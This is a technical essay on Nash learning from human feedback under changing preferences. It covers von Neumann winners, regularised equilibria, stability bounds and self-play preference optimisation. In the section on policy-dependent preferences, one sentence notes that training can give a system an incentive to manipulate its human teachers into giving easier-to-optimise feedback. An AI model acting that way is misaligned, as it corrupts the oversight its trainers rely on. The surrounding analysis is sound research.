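# Nash learning from human feedback when preferences change during training

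## The preference game, its winner, and three ways preferences can move

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) treat training as a game between two players, each of whom gains when people prefer that player's response to the other's. A language model is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Related methods, including self-play preference optimisation and an online form of identity preference optimisation (IPO), have the same goal or a similar one.

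The standard proofs for these methods assume a single fixed function that gives how often people prefer any response to any other. But people's preferences can change while a developer collects comparisons, trains a model and deploys it, and so can the instruments that measure those preferences. How much of the theory still holds depends on the definitions of the function, the game and its winner, and on the kind of change.

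### From comparisons to a preference function

In the more familiar approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses people's comparisons to fit a reward model r, which gives each response a score. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer y to y' with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then pushes the language model towards responses with high reward.

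Munos and colleagues leave out the scores and work with the comparisons themselves. Their preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y', given the prompt x. (The prompt drops out of the notation below where nothing depends on it.) They impose one condition, antisymmetry:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y).

A response is therefore preferred to itself with probability 1/2. The margin, M = 2P − 1, is often easier to work with. It is 0 for a tie, 1 for a certain win and −1 for a certain loss, and antisymmetry becomes M(y, y') = −M(y', y). In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) used this form for a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins.

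The win rate of one policy against another, P(π ≻ π'), is the average of P over prompts and over pairs of responses, one drawn from π and one from π'. A policy can therefore win on average while losing on some prompts, for example by winning on recipes and losing on medical questions. The best policy overall cannot lose on any prompt if policies can treat each prompt separately, because an opponent could copy it on every other prompt, beat it on that one, and win overall. This guarantee doesn't apply to a real network, because it shares parameters across prompts.

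### A cycle that no reward can fit

Munos and colleagues give a small example with three responses and three people, here with names added.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| Ben | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| Cleo | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

Each person has a consistent ranking. But if one of the three is picked at random, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3 (Ada and Cleo, for example, both prefer y₁ to y₂). No reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁). If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts 1/2 for every pair.

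How often real preferences form cycles is less certain. Dudík and colleagues point to practical comparison problems in which no single option beats all the others. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) cites both older psychological work on intransitive choice and high rates of disagreement among the people who label training data. But disagreement alone does not create a cycle. If 60 per cent of people rank three responses one way and 40 per cent rank them in reverse, every pairwise comparison follows the majority's ranking. The case for doing without a reward model rests more on the fact that cycles can occur and a reward model cannot represent them than on any measured frequency of cycles in language-model data.

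### The von Neumann winner

With a cycle there is no best response. There is still a best way of choosing at random. In the preference game two players each pick a policy, and each receives as payoff the probability that people prefer the response from that player's policy to the response from the other's. A von Neumann winner is a policy π* with

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π.

In the example, the winner gives each response probability 1/3. Against y₁, it scores 1/2 when it draws y₁, 1/3 when it draws y₂ and 2/3 when it draws y₃, for an average of 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 against y₂ and y₃. To score at least 1/2 against y₁, a mixture must put at least as much weight on y₃ as on y₂. Against y₂, it must put at least as much on y₁ as on y₃, and against y₃, at least as much on y₂ as on y₁. Only equal weights satisfy all three conditions.

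Such a policy exists for every preference function over finitely many responses, and the reason is short. Write M(π, π') for the expected margin between two policies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best margin that the first player can secure against any opponent equals the lowest margin to which the second player can hold the first:

max_π min_π' M(π, π') = min_π' max_π M(π, π').

Call this common value v. Since M(π, π') = −M(π', π), exchanging the two players turns v into −v, so v must be 0. The first player therefore has a policy with a margin of at least 0, and so a win rate of at least half, against every opponent. Dudík and colleagues state the result in this form. The argument requires that players be free to randomise and that both sides of the equation contain the same M. If people judged the first player's deviations by one set of preferences and the second player's by another,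 we could not conclude that v is 0 by exchanging the players.

When one response beats every other (voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner), the von Neumann winner is unique and always gives that response. Swamy and colleagues note that when a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner coincides with the policy that maximises the reward. Adding ten duplicates of a response can change which option wins the most pairwise contests, or which does best against a randomly drawn rival, but it does not change the von Neumann winner's guarantee.

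The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 as a way for an electorate to choose among candidates by lottery, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Voting theorists call the result a maximal lottery. Dudík and colleagues arrived at it from online learning, with web search as their main example, and named it the "von Neumann winner". Swamy and colleagues prefer the name "minimax winner" and cite all three earlier sources.

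The von Neumann winner's guarantee concerns the population as a whole, so it can still leave a large minority with the response they like less every time. If 51 per cent of people prefer A to B and 49 per cent prefer B to A, then A is a Condorcet winner, and the von Neumann winner always gives A. This contradicts the suggestion by Swamy and colleagues that a randomised winner never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. The winner spreads its probability over several responses when the majorities form a cycle or when responses tie, not merely because people disagree.

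### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice developers do not let the model move freely. They choose a reference policy μ, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training, and charge each player for departing from it. The charge is τ·KL(π, μ), where the strength τ is a positive number and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), which is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The first player's payoff becomes

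P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ).

Munos and colleagues motivate the penalty by noting that a learned preference model is often more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and that the reference policy may be known to be safe. The penalty also matters mathematically, because the game can have many winners without it. If people are indifferent between two responses, for example, every mixture of them wins. The penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy, and Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. Its policy is called the regularised equilibrium.

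Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, characterise it by an equation:

π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The derivation starts by holding the opponent's policy fixed at π'. The policy π that maximises the win rate minus the penalty then gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(w/τ), where w is the response's win rate against π'. At equilibrium neither player can improve and, by symmetry, both play the same policy, so π' = π. The unknown policy now appears on both sides of the formula, so a developer has to approach the solution by repeated updates instead of computing it directly.

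In the 51–49 case the equation has an exact solution. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. A's win rate against any mixture of the two is 0.01 higher than B's, so the ratio of A's probability to B's is exp(0.01/τ). At τ = 0.1 the equilibrium gives A about 52.5 per cent of the time, at τ = 0.01 about 73 per cent, and at τ = 0.001 nearly always. The penalty thus restores some of the spread that the winner lacks without it, by an amount that depends on τ, μ and how people's preferences divide. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and a response with probability 0 under that policy stays at 0.

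The price is a weaker promise. Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives, for every rival policy π,

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − τ·[KL(π, μ) − KL(π*, μ)],

where π* is now the regularised equilibrium. It beats or ties every policy that is no further from the reference policy than it is itself. A policy that has moved further away may beat it more than half the time, by up to the amount in the last term.

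### What can move

In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the equilibrium of this game the aligned policy, meaning that no rival dominates it under the given preferences. They also argue that once a system interacts repeatedly with people, developers can no longer treat alignment as a single objective fixed at training time. The two positions are compatible only if one can say which preferences define the equilibrium, and when people held them.

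Munos and colleagues define P(y ≻ y' | x) as the probability that a person Z, drawn from a distribution ν over people, prefers y to y' given x. So P can change because individuals change their minds or because the mix of people shifts. Suppose the three people above represent types, and people like Ada grow from a third of the population to 40 per cent while the other two types shrink to 30 per cent each. Now y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.7, y₃ beats y₁ with probability 0.7, and y₂ beats y₃ with probability 0.6. The new winner gives y₁ probability 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. The response Ada likes least has become more common along with her favourite, because in a three-way cycle each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

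Any observed change in P, or in what a developer believes P to be, can have one of three causes, which are worth distinguishing because their consequences differ. A café example can illustrate all three.

A café owner asks twenty customers whether they prefer the dark roast to the light, and a month later asks two hundred. The share preferring the dark roast falls from 60 to 52 per cent, but only the estimate has changed, not the customers' preferences. With twenty answers, an error of ten points is ordinary. The same happens in training when a developer relearns the preference model from new comparisons. Munos and colleagues observe that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the learned function equals the true preference function P on every pair the data cover, whichever policy supplied the responses. With limited data, its accuracy on a pair depends on how many comparisons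 involve similar responses. Reward models have a further problem. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that supplied the responses, even with unlimited data. An estimate can therefore change with the policy even when people's preferences stay the same. The winner under those preferences also stays the same, and better measurement brings the training target back towards it.

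Drift is a change in the preference function that does not depend on the policy being trained. For example, when the weather turns hot in June, customers begin to prefer iced coffee, regardless of what the café has been serving. Let P_t be the preference function at training step t. Each P_t has its own winner, so the target is always well defined, but it changes over time, and a policy trained on May's comparisons may lose in July. Preferences can also vary from one comparison to the next without drift. In the basic model of Dudík and colleagues, every round has a new context and a new table of preferences, but these are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the winner is defined by the average preferences.

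Suppose, finally, that the café serves only dark roast for a year. Its regulars get used to it and start to find light roast thin, which would not have happened if the café had served both. These are policy-dependent preferences, written P_π because they change with the policy that people encounter. They can arise without manipulation, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention a form in which training gives a system an incentive to manipulate its human teachers into giving feedback that is easier to optimise. Policy-dependent preferences make it hard to define the winner of the preference game, because whether π "wins at least half the time against π'" depends on who judges, and people who have lived with π may judge differently from those who have lived with π'.

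A shift in the mix of people can fall under either of the last two headings. If a new office block brings different customers to the café, the mix has drifted. If lovers of light roast leave because the café stopped serving it, the policy has changed the mix. The classification also depends on whose preferences the developer means to satisfy. When a developer replaces one group of paid annotators with another, the preference function used in training changes at once. This is drift if the developer's target is the annotators' judgement, but if the target is the users' judgement, which hasn't changed, only the estimate of it has moved.

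Comparisons collected during training are not enough to identify which of the three causes is responsible, because each can produce the same change in the recorded win rates. Telling them apart also requires large repeated samples of the same comparisons, to show whether the change exceeds sampling error, and a similar group of people who have not used the model, to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

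## How far the winner moves when preferences change a little

A change in the preference function P can change the von Neumann winner, even if a developer can recompute the winner exactly after every change, so that learning adds no error. In some populations, a small change in P moves the winner slightly. In others, a small change switches the winner from always giving one response to always giving another.

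### A population in which the winner moves smoothly

Munos and colleagues argue that the winner depends less on the mix of people than the response with the highest reward does. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference about one pair of responses and chooses at random on the other two.

| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
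| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

The number ε measures how far the population departs from an even split. People without a firm preference on a pair divide equally, so the margin on each pair equals the share of the type that cares about it. Thus y₂ beats y₁ by 1/3 − ε, y₁ beats y₃ by 1/3 + ε/2, and y₃ beats y₂ by the same amount. Each response's probability is again proportional to the margin between the other two, and the margins here add up to 1, so the winner is

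(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

If type 1 shrinks from a third of the population to 30 per cent, the winner moves from equal thirds to 35, 35 and 30 per cent.

By contrast, a policy that maximises a learned reward switches abruptly at ε = 0. When the data contain every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. That average is 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ and exactly 1/2 for y₃. The policy therefore always gives y₁ when type 1 makes up 33 per cent of the population and y₂ when it makes up 34 per cent. Munos and colleagues conclude that the winner is the more stable target, which is true for this population. But the example is in the middle of a cycle, where the winner is most stable, and at a three-way tie in average win rates, where a small change in preferences most easily changes the reward-maximising answer.

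### Two responses and a complete switch

With only two responses, a and b, no cycle is possible. The winner always gives a when P(a ≻ b) = 0.51 and always gives b when it is 0.49, so the policy changes completely if two people in a hundred switch their preference from a to b. The reward-maximising policy switches in the same way.

Voting theorists know this property well. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) compares the maximal lottery, its name for the winner, with random dictatorship, which picks a random voter's favourite. As support for option a over option b rises from 0 to 100 per cent, random dictatorship raises a's probability in proportion, while the maximal lottery stays at b until support reaches 50 per cent and then switches to a. At exactly 50 per cent, every mixture of the two is a maximal lottery.

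That is a possible reason to prefer random dictatorship as a training target, but random dictatorship requires everyone's first choice among all the responses, which P does not contain. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is a tie, just as it is in a population where all six rankings are equally common. Yet random dictatorship never chooses B in the first population and chooses it a third of the time in the second.

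The other drawback is a loss of consistency. Brandl and colleagues set two requirements. First, if two groups would each accept the same lottery, the merged group should accept it too. Second, adding variants of one response should leave the probabilities of the other responses unchanged, and the variants should divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. Under mild background conditions, the maximal lottery is the only rule that meets both requirements, and random dictatorship fails the second. A developer might well want both properties, especially since a language model can produce endless variants of the same answer, but getting them means accepting the jump at one half.

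### Where the jumps occur

As long as the three margins in a cycle keep their directions, the winner mixes all three responses. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves more generally that weighted rock–paper–scissors games with any positive weights have an equilibrium that uses every option. With three options, the probabilities are ratios of margins, so they vary smoothly as the margins change.

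The winner's probabilities can still change a lot when preferences change slightly. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by 51 per cent to 49, every margin is 0.02 and the winner is an equal mix of the three. Raising one majority to 52 per cent doubles its margin to 0.04 and raises the probability of the response outside that pair from 33 to 50 per cent. If every majority were 75 per cent instead, the same one-point increase would raise that probability only to about 34 per cent.

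The winner can jump when one of the margins changes sign. Suppose type 1 in the example of Munos and colleagues shrinks to 2 per cent, with 49 per cent in each of the other types. The winner is then (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). If the 2 per cent in type 1 now switch to preferring y₁ to y₂, y₁ beats both rivals. That makes it a Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on y₁, and the probability of y₂ falls from 49 per cent to zero. The reward-maximising policy doesn't move, because y₁ has the highest average win rate both before and after the change. Here the von Neumann winner moves more than the reward-maximising policy, the reverse of the comparison elsewhere in the same example. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) calls a cycle with one slim, easily reversed margin a "fragile consensus".

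The winner can't shrink gradually from three responses to two and then to one, because a winner that mixes exactly two responses needs an exact tie between them. Without a tie, dropping the weaker response would improve the mixture. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) shows more generally that in a randomly drawn symmetric game, the optimal mixture contains an odd number of options with probability one. When y₃'s share shrinks to zero, the remaining mixture of y₁ and y₂ is therefore optimal only if the two are exactly tied.

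With four or more responses, the winner can jump even though no majority preference reverses, because a response outside the winning mixture can start to beat that mixture. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 0.65. A fourth response, y₄, loses to y₁ with probability 0.70 but beats y₂ with probability 0.60 and y₃ with probability 0.59. An equal mixture of the first three beats y₄ with probability (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.41)/3, just over half, so this mixture is the winner and y₄ has no weight. If the probability that y₄ beats y₃ rises to 0.61, every majority preference stays the same, but the equal mixture beats y₄ slightly less than half the time. The new winner puts about 24 per cent of its probability on y₁, 43 per cent on y₃, 33 per cent on y₄ and none on y₂.

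Brandl and colleagues show that if a sequence of preference functions approaches a limit, and their winners approach some policy, then that policy is a winner at the limit. This property is called upper hemicontinuity. They also show that the populations with exactly one winner form an open and dense set. This means that a small enough change preserves uniqueness, and that there is a population with a unique winner arbitrarily close to any population without one. The winner therefore moves continuously wherever it is unique, and can jump only where P has several winners.

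Points with several maximal lotteries are rare. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the set of them as negligible, and an odd number of voters with strict rankings always has a unique maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) concludes that adding any single voter to an electorate with several maximal lotteries therefore leaves exactly one.

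These results are less reassuring when preferences drift. A population picked at random will almost never be exactly tied, but one that drifts gradually from 51–49 to 49–51 must pass through a tie. If a single voter can break the tie, the whole policy can depend on which voter takes part.

How often drifting preferences would make the policy jump depends on whether real preferences form cycles. Brandl and colleagues report strong evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters in which the frequency of Condorcet winners fell from 98 per cent with three alternatives to 59 per cent with fifty. When there is a Condorcet winner, its majority can shrink from 90 to 51 per cent without changing the target policy. A language model chooses among far more than fifty responses, many of them close variants, so the election figures do not transfer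 directly, but they suggest that smooth movement within a cycle may not be the usual case.

### The old winner's win rate falls only slightly

A jump in the policy does not imply a jump in how well the old policy performs. Suppose that no entry of P changes by more than δ, and call the new function P'. The win rate of one policy against another is an average of entries, so it also changes by at most δ. The old winner π* had a win rate of at least 1/2 against every rival π, and therefore

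P'(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − δ for every policy π.

In the two-response case δ is 0.02, so the bound guarantees that a's win rate is at least 0.48 after the change. Its actual win rate against b is 0.49. The bound is exact if the population starts at a tie, because a is then one of the winners and a change of δ against it lowers its win rate to exactly 1/2 − δ.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) states a similar result for games in general, and lists fluctuating preferences among the reasons payoffs may differ from the model's. If payoffs change by at most δ, no player in an old equilibrium can gain more than 2δ by switching, because the payoff from switching may rise by δ and the payoff from staying may fall by δ. In the preference game, a player who stays with the same policy as the opponent receives 1/2 whatever P is, so switching can gain at most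 δ.

The same argument applies to measurement error. If a developer's estimate of P is within δ of the truth everywhere, the winner computed from that estimate wins with probability at least 1/2 − δ against any other policy under people's actual preferences. For example, if people prefer one of two responses by 51–49, a developer who collects 1,000 independent comparisons will find a majority for the wrong response about one time in four. The resulting policy will always choose the wrong response, but it will lose to the correct policy by only 49 to 51.

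Changes accumulate, however. If every entry of P can drift by half a percentage point a month, a winner computed in January is guaranteed a win rate of only 44 per cent against its strongest rival a year later. This bound is often pessimistic, because it assumes that every entry moves in the least favourable direction. The old winner's win rate depends only on comparisons that involve a response it gives, so it does not change if people change their minds about two responses it never produces.

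Win rates also don't show how a change in preferences affects individuals. When the population moves from 51–49 in favor of a to 49–51, the policy's win rate barely changes, but someone who firmly prefers a goes from always receiving it to never receiving it.

### What the penalty for leaving the reference policy adds

The regularised equilibrium changes continuously with the preferences. If no entry of P changes by more than δ, the total absolute change in the equilibrium probabilities is at most δ/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty. The proof, derived here from the equilibrium condition, uses only antisymmetry and a standard inequality.

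Let π₁ be the equilibrium under P₁ and π₂ the equilibrium under P₂, with the same reference policy μ. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition gives, for each response y that μ can produce,

τ·log π₁(y) = τ·log μ(y) + P₁(y ≻ π₁) − c₁,

where c₁ is the same for every response. The corresponding equation holds for π₂. Subtract one from the other, multiply by d(y) = π₁(y) − π₂(y), and add up over all responses. The reference policy cancels, and the constants disappear because the differences d(y) sum to zero. What remains is

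τ·[KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁)] = Σ d(y)·[P₁(y ≻ π₁) − P₂(y ≻ π₂)].

The bracket on the right mixes two changes, one in the preferences and one in the opponent. Adding and subtracting P₂(y ≻ π₁) separates them. The part due to the opponent is the bilinear term

Σ Σ d(y)·d(y')·P₂(y ≻ y').

This term is zero by antisymmetry. Because P₂(y ≻ y') and P₂(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, the double sum equals half the square of Σ d(y), and Σ d(y) = 0. The part due to the preferences is at most δ·D, where D = Σ |d(y)| is the total absolute change.

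Pinsker's inequality says that each Kullback–Leibler divergence is at least D²/2. The left side is therefore at least τ·D², so τ·D² ≤ δ·D, and hence

D ≤ δ/τ.

D reaches its maximum of 2 when the two policies have no response in common, so the bound is informative only if δ is less than 2τ.

Published results have the same form. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) studies how the equilibrium changes between contexts when people compare AI agents. It shows that the equilibrium moves by at most the change in payoffs divided by κ, which measures how strongly the penalty curves. The payoffs in that paper are margins, which change by up to 2δ, and the matching value of κ is 2τ, so the ratio is again δ/τ. Strictly, the theorem does not cover the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because the slope of that penalty becomes infinite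 as a probability approaches zero. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) study the language-model game directly, and both prove that the equilibrium moves by at most a constant multiple of the change in preferences.

The earlier 51–49 calculation, which assumed an even reference policy, extends to any preference split between two responses. The log of the ratio of a's probability to b's is (P(a ≻ b) − 1/2)/τ. To see the drawback of this stability, suppose P(a ≻ b) falls from 0.52 to 0.48, so that δ = 0.04.

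| Penalty strength τ | Probability of a at 0.52 | Probability of a at 0.48 | Total absolute change | Bound δ/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1.52 | 4 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 2 | None |

At τ = 0.1 the policy barely changes, and the bound overstates the movement by a factor of two. At τ = 0.01 the policy is still a continuous function of P, but a four-point change in P reverses most of the policy, and the bound of 4 is larger than any possible change. A developer who weakens the penalty to get closer to the von Neumann winner therefore gets a policy that shifts almost as abruptly as the winner does. The choice of τ also matters for methods such as Nash-MD, which have to follow the regularised equilibrium as it moves.

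A strong penalty makes the policy less responsive to all preferences, including firm and lasting ones. At τ = 0.1, with the same even reference policy, a response that 70 per cent of people prefer appears only 88 per cent of the time. The effect is larger when the reference policy favours the less popular response. If it gives response a 90 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of people prefer response b, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 still gives response a about 55 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.01, it nearly always gives response b.

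## Self-play with a no-regret algorithm: what the SPO guarantee says under change

The bounds on how far a winner moves apply once a developer has computed the winner. Finding it requires training, and preferences may change during that training. Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimisation (SPO) is a good place to start because the proof behind it has two steps, and only the second requires a fixed preference function.

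### How SPO trains a policy

In each round of SPO, the current policy produces at least two responses to the same prompt, and a judge compares every pair. Each response's reward is its share of wins against the others, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For example, a response that beats two of three others has a 2/3 share of wins and a reward of 1/3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these rewards directly, without a fitted reward model, to make the winning responses more likely. The next round begins with the updated policy.

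For tasks without prompts, such as controlling a simulated robot, Swamy and colleagues save effort by keeping a queue of recent attempts, usually 10 to 100, and scoring each new attempt against the queue. This doesn't work for language models, because responses to different prompts are not comparable.

The idealised version of the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·M(y, π_t)),

where η is the step size and M(y, π_t) is the expected margin of response y against the current policy. This rule is called multiplicative weights, or Hedge. SPPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), starts from the same rule with the win rate P in place of the margin M. Since M = 2P − 1, the substitution only halves the effective step size. SPPO then approximates each update from a finite sample of responses. Swamy and colleagues did not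 test SPO on language models, but *REBEL* (2024) describes how to do so with a learned preference model as the judge.

The rewards in SPO change from round to round even when nobody's preferences do. A good joke wins most of its comparisons while the policy's other jokes are poor, and only half of them once the others are equally good. SPO therefore needs a learning rule that can cope with changing rewards. A no-regret algorithm is such a rule. If ℓ_t(p) is the loss that policy p would suffer in round t, and p_t is the policy the algorithm actually uses, then for any sequence of linear losses between −1 and 1,

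Σ ℓ_t(p_t) − min_q Σ ℓ_t(q) ≤ Reg(T),

where the sums run over T rounds and Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. The left side is the regret, the amount by which the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight. Multiplicative weights has this property.

### Why one player can replace two

The traditional way to solve a game with no-regret algorithms is to run two of them against each other. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) restates the classical result, which goes back to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium at a rate set by their regrets. For language models, this would mean holding two large models in memory and training each against an opponent that is also changing, which is often unstable.

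Because M is antisymmetric, training a single policy against itself gives the same result as training two policies against each other, so no second model is needed. Suppose both players start with the same policy p₁ and use the same algorithm. The first player's loss for choosing σ is −M(σ, p₁). The second player's loss is the first player's margin, M(p₁, σ), which by antisymmetry also equals −M(σ, p₁). Since the players face the same losses, they make the same update, and their policies stay equal in every round, provided they share any random numbers the algorithm uses.

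Swamy and colleagues conclude that the average policy p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_T)/T is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate von Neumann winner. With a single player, the argument is short. The loss in round t is ℓ_t(p) = −M(p, p_t). A policy ties with itself, so ℓ_t(p_t) = 0, and the regret bound becomes

Σ M(q, p_t) ≤ Reg(T) for every policy q.

That is the first step. The second uses the fact that M(q, ·) is an average over the opponent's responses. The mean of q's margins against p₁, …, p_T therefore equals its margin against their mixture:

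M(q, p̄) = (1/T) Σ M(q, p_t) ≤ Reg(T)/T.

So no policy beats p̄ by a margin of more than Reg(T)/T, which means p̄ wins at least 1/2 − Reg(T)/(2T) of the time against any policy. The theorem has a factor of 2 because an approximate equilibrium is defined by the sum of both players' shortfalls.

The theorem covers the mixture but not the last policy. A developer could use the mixture by picking one of the T saved policies at random for each response. Swamy and colleagues note that a different no-regret algorithm, optimistic mirror descent, would make the last policy converge as well.

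The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow when there are many possible responses. For single-step problems with n possible responses, the SPO bound makes the average policy an 8√(ln n/T)-approximate winner after T rounds. If responses are 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, ln n is about 1,080, and the bound requires about seven million rounds to guarantee a win rate of 47.5 per cent against every rival. In each round, the algorithm needs the expected margin of every possible response, including those it did not produce. Actual training may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem alone does not guarantee a near-winner after a few thousand updates.

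### Experiments with unchanging preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested whether SPO finds the winner when comparisons form a cycle, and how it compares with a method that uses a reward model continually retrained on fresh comparisons. Their simplest experiment uses a population like the three-type example of Munos and colleagues, in which each group cares about one pair of options. They trained for 50 million steps on each of several mixes of groups and recorded how often the policy chose each option over the whole run. SPO's frequencies almost exactly matched the winner. The reward-model method usually ended up choosing only one option.

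A second cyclic experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. A walk loses to walks that finish in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, so every direction is beaten by another one. A smaller preference favours finishing at least 10 units from the centre. By symmetry, the winner should spread its finishing positions evenly around a circle. The robot did so only on average, because its finishing position kept moving around the circle during training. Unlike the average policy, a policy saved at any one moment, including the last, would mostly finish in one direction and would lose to a policy that finished slightly further round.

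The remaining experiments used standard simulated control tasks.

| Basis of the comparisons | Result for SPO against the reward-model method |
|---|---|
| Higher total reward wins | As good or better, with about 1 million comparisons against 2.5 million |
| Higher total reward wins, but some answers are reversed at random | Similar on some tasks, noticeably worse on others |
| Higher reward wins, subject to a cap on reward in the last quarter of the attempt | SPO reliably learned to earn its reward early, and the reward-model method often struggled to |

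Random reversals hurt SPO because it has no fitted model to average out the noise.

All of these experiments used a fixed preference function. The group sizes were constant, a few lines of unchanging code scored the robot's walks, and the random reversals had a constant probability. The results therefore support the theorem under the conditions it assumes but provide no evidence about drift. The implementation would also respond to drift with some delay, because for some tasks the learning algorithm stores up to a million past steps with the rewards they received at the time. Swamy and colleagues shortened this memory for some experiments to keep its preference information from becoming too stale. In those experiments only the policy's opponents had changed, but if preferences drifted, the stored rewards would also reflect outdated judgements.

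### What survives when preferences change

Now let the margin function in round t be M_t. The regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, and SPO already relies on this because its opponent changes every round. Nothing in the bound requires the losses to come from the same preference function. As long as each M_t is antisymmetric, the policy still ties with itself in every round, so the first step of the proof goes through unchanged:

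Σ M_t(q, p_t) ≤ Reg(T) for every fixed policy q.

If each round is judged by that round's preferences, no fixed policy would have beaten the sequence p₁, …, p_T more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/(2T) of the time. This bound holds even if the preferences change quickly and never settle.

Dudík and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2015 for two learners that each choose one option per round and see only which option won. Their regret is how much a fixed policy would have gained against both choices, under each round's preferences. Over T rounds, it grows in proportion to √T, up to other factors, even when an adversary picks the preferences and the context in every round, as long as the adversary sets each round's preferences without seeing which options the learners draw. The proof adds the two learners' individual regret bounds. The actual outcomes cancel because one learner's gain is the other's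 loss, and the bound then follows from the antisymmetry of the preferences.

However, the inequality is weaker than it may appear, because it compares the sequence only with policies that stay fixed throughout. *ANACONDA* (2022), a study of pairwise comparisons, warns that a fixed benchmark soon becomes meaningless when preferences change, and it measures regret against a changing benchmark instead. The inequality also uses the preferences people actually had in round t, which may differ from those they would have had if training had followed q. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) calls the ordinary comparison "hardly interpretable" when losses depend on the learner's earlier choices.

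Changing preferences do little harm in one favourable case. Suppose the same response beats every other by a margin of at least Δ in every round, and no margin between two other responses exceeds Δ. Swamy and colleagues show that multiplicative weights then converges faster than usual when the preference function is fixed. Their proof compares the winning response with its rivals one round at a time, so the same argument works when the preferences vary within these limits. If the policy starts uniform over n responses, the log of the ratio between the winner's probability and any rival's grows by at least ηΔ/n per round. People can therefore change their minds about the losing responses, or about how much they like the winner, without pulling the policy away from it.

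### A reversal halfway through training

When the winner changes, a policy can have low regret and still perform poorly for a long period. Suppose everyone prefers response a to response b for 500 rounds, then prefers b to a for the next 500. The policy starts at 50–50 and uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and full information about both margins.

If everyone prefers a, the margin of a against the current policy is π_t(b) and the margin of b is −π_t(a). The difference is 1 whatever the policy, so each round adds 0.1 to the logarithm of the ratio of a's probability to b's. After 500 rounds this logarithm is 50. From then on each round subtracts 0.1.

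| Round | Logarithm of the ratio | Probability of a | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | a |
| 47 | 4.6 | 99% | a |
| 501 | 50 | Almost 100% | b |
| 955 | 4.6 | 99% | b |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 52% | b |

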